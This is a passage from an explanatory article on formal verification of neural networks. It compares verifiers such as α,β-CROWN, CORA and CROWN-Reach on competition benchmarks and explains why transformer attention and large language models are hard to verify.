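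Ladner and colleagues also report results for wider versions of these networks. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider network was slightly more accurate (85.4% compared with 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust on a smaller share of images (60.3% compared with 66.0%). The wider network may still be at least as robust, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the wider one would be correct and robust on 74.6% of images and the narrower one on 72.6%.

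For changes of up to 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of images for both widths, even though the allowed change was four times as large. This is probably because training for larger changes leaves fewer undecided neurons. It also produces a less accurate network, so fewer images need a proof.

Verification can still take a lot of computation after this kind of training. Across six networks and 60,000 problems, the 2,994 runs that timed out would alone take almost 35 days if run one after another.

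### Does one verifier dominate?

For networks alone, α,β-CROWN is the clear leader. In the 2025 results, it got the maximum score of 1,600 when the organisers allowed a tiny rounding error in counterexamples, so no other tool did better on any of the 16 benchmarks. Under the organisers' stricter rule for accepting counterexamples, at least one tool beat it on at least one benchmark.

Tools that solved fewer problems overall may still have solved some that α,β-CROWN left open, but the totals don't show whether they did. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. This makes each tool less likely to solve problems that the others can't.

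The tools for closed loops complement each other more. CROWN-Reach settled all 21 problems that any tool settled in full, but took about 100 times as long as CORA on the quadrotor. CORA failed on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute. It makes sense to try both on a new system.

These comparisons are public and use standard hardware, but they aren't fully independent. The organisers of VNN-COMP include developers of CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed 7 of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track. The developers of the four closed-loop tools co-wrote the ARCH-COMP report.

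### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which are harder to enclose than the networks above. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words. It computes three vectors for each token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Its attention step then combines them:

1. The score for tokens i and j is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
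2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).
3. The output for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, and a zonotope can represent the result exactly. In attention, both factors depend on the input. For example, if a query and a key both equal x, with x between −1 and 1, their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two factors as unrelated.

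Softmax is difficult because every weight depends on every score. Suppose there are two tokens, both with the value 10, and each score lies between −1 and 1. The weighted average is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately can only place the average between 2.4 and 17.6.

The number of scores also grows with the square of the number of tokens. A small image cut into 16 patches has 256 pairs of patches. A language model processing 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, even if it compares each token only with itself and earlier ones, and it computes the scores many times in every layer.

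The transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP is correspondingly small. Its two image classifiers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. They are shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and they use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the input, whereas batch normalisation is an affine step once training is finished. The property to be verified is robustness to pixel changes of up to 1/255. The competition's image-generation benchmark also includes vision transformers. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs.

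Some openly published language models have reached a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the bigger of the two classifiers. Neither competition includes a proof about a model that generates text. In safeNLP, a language model converts sentences into numbers, but the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

Verifying a text generator would also require a different kind of property, such as "the model never gives dangerous medical advice", which has no agreed mathematical definition. The input set would have to contain every relevant way of phrasing a request. Each token the model generates becomes part of its next input, so a 1,000-token reply is a closed loop with twice as many steps as CartPole.
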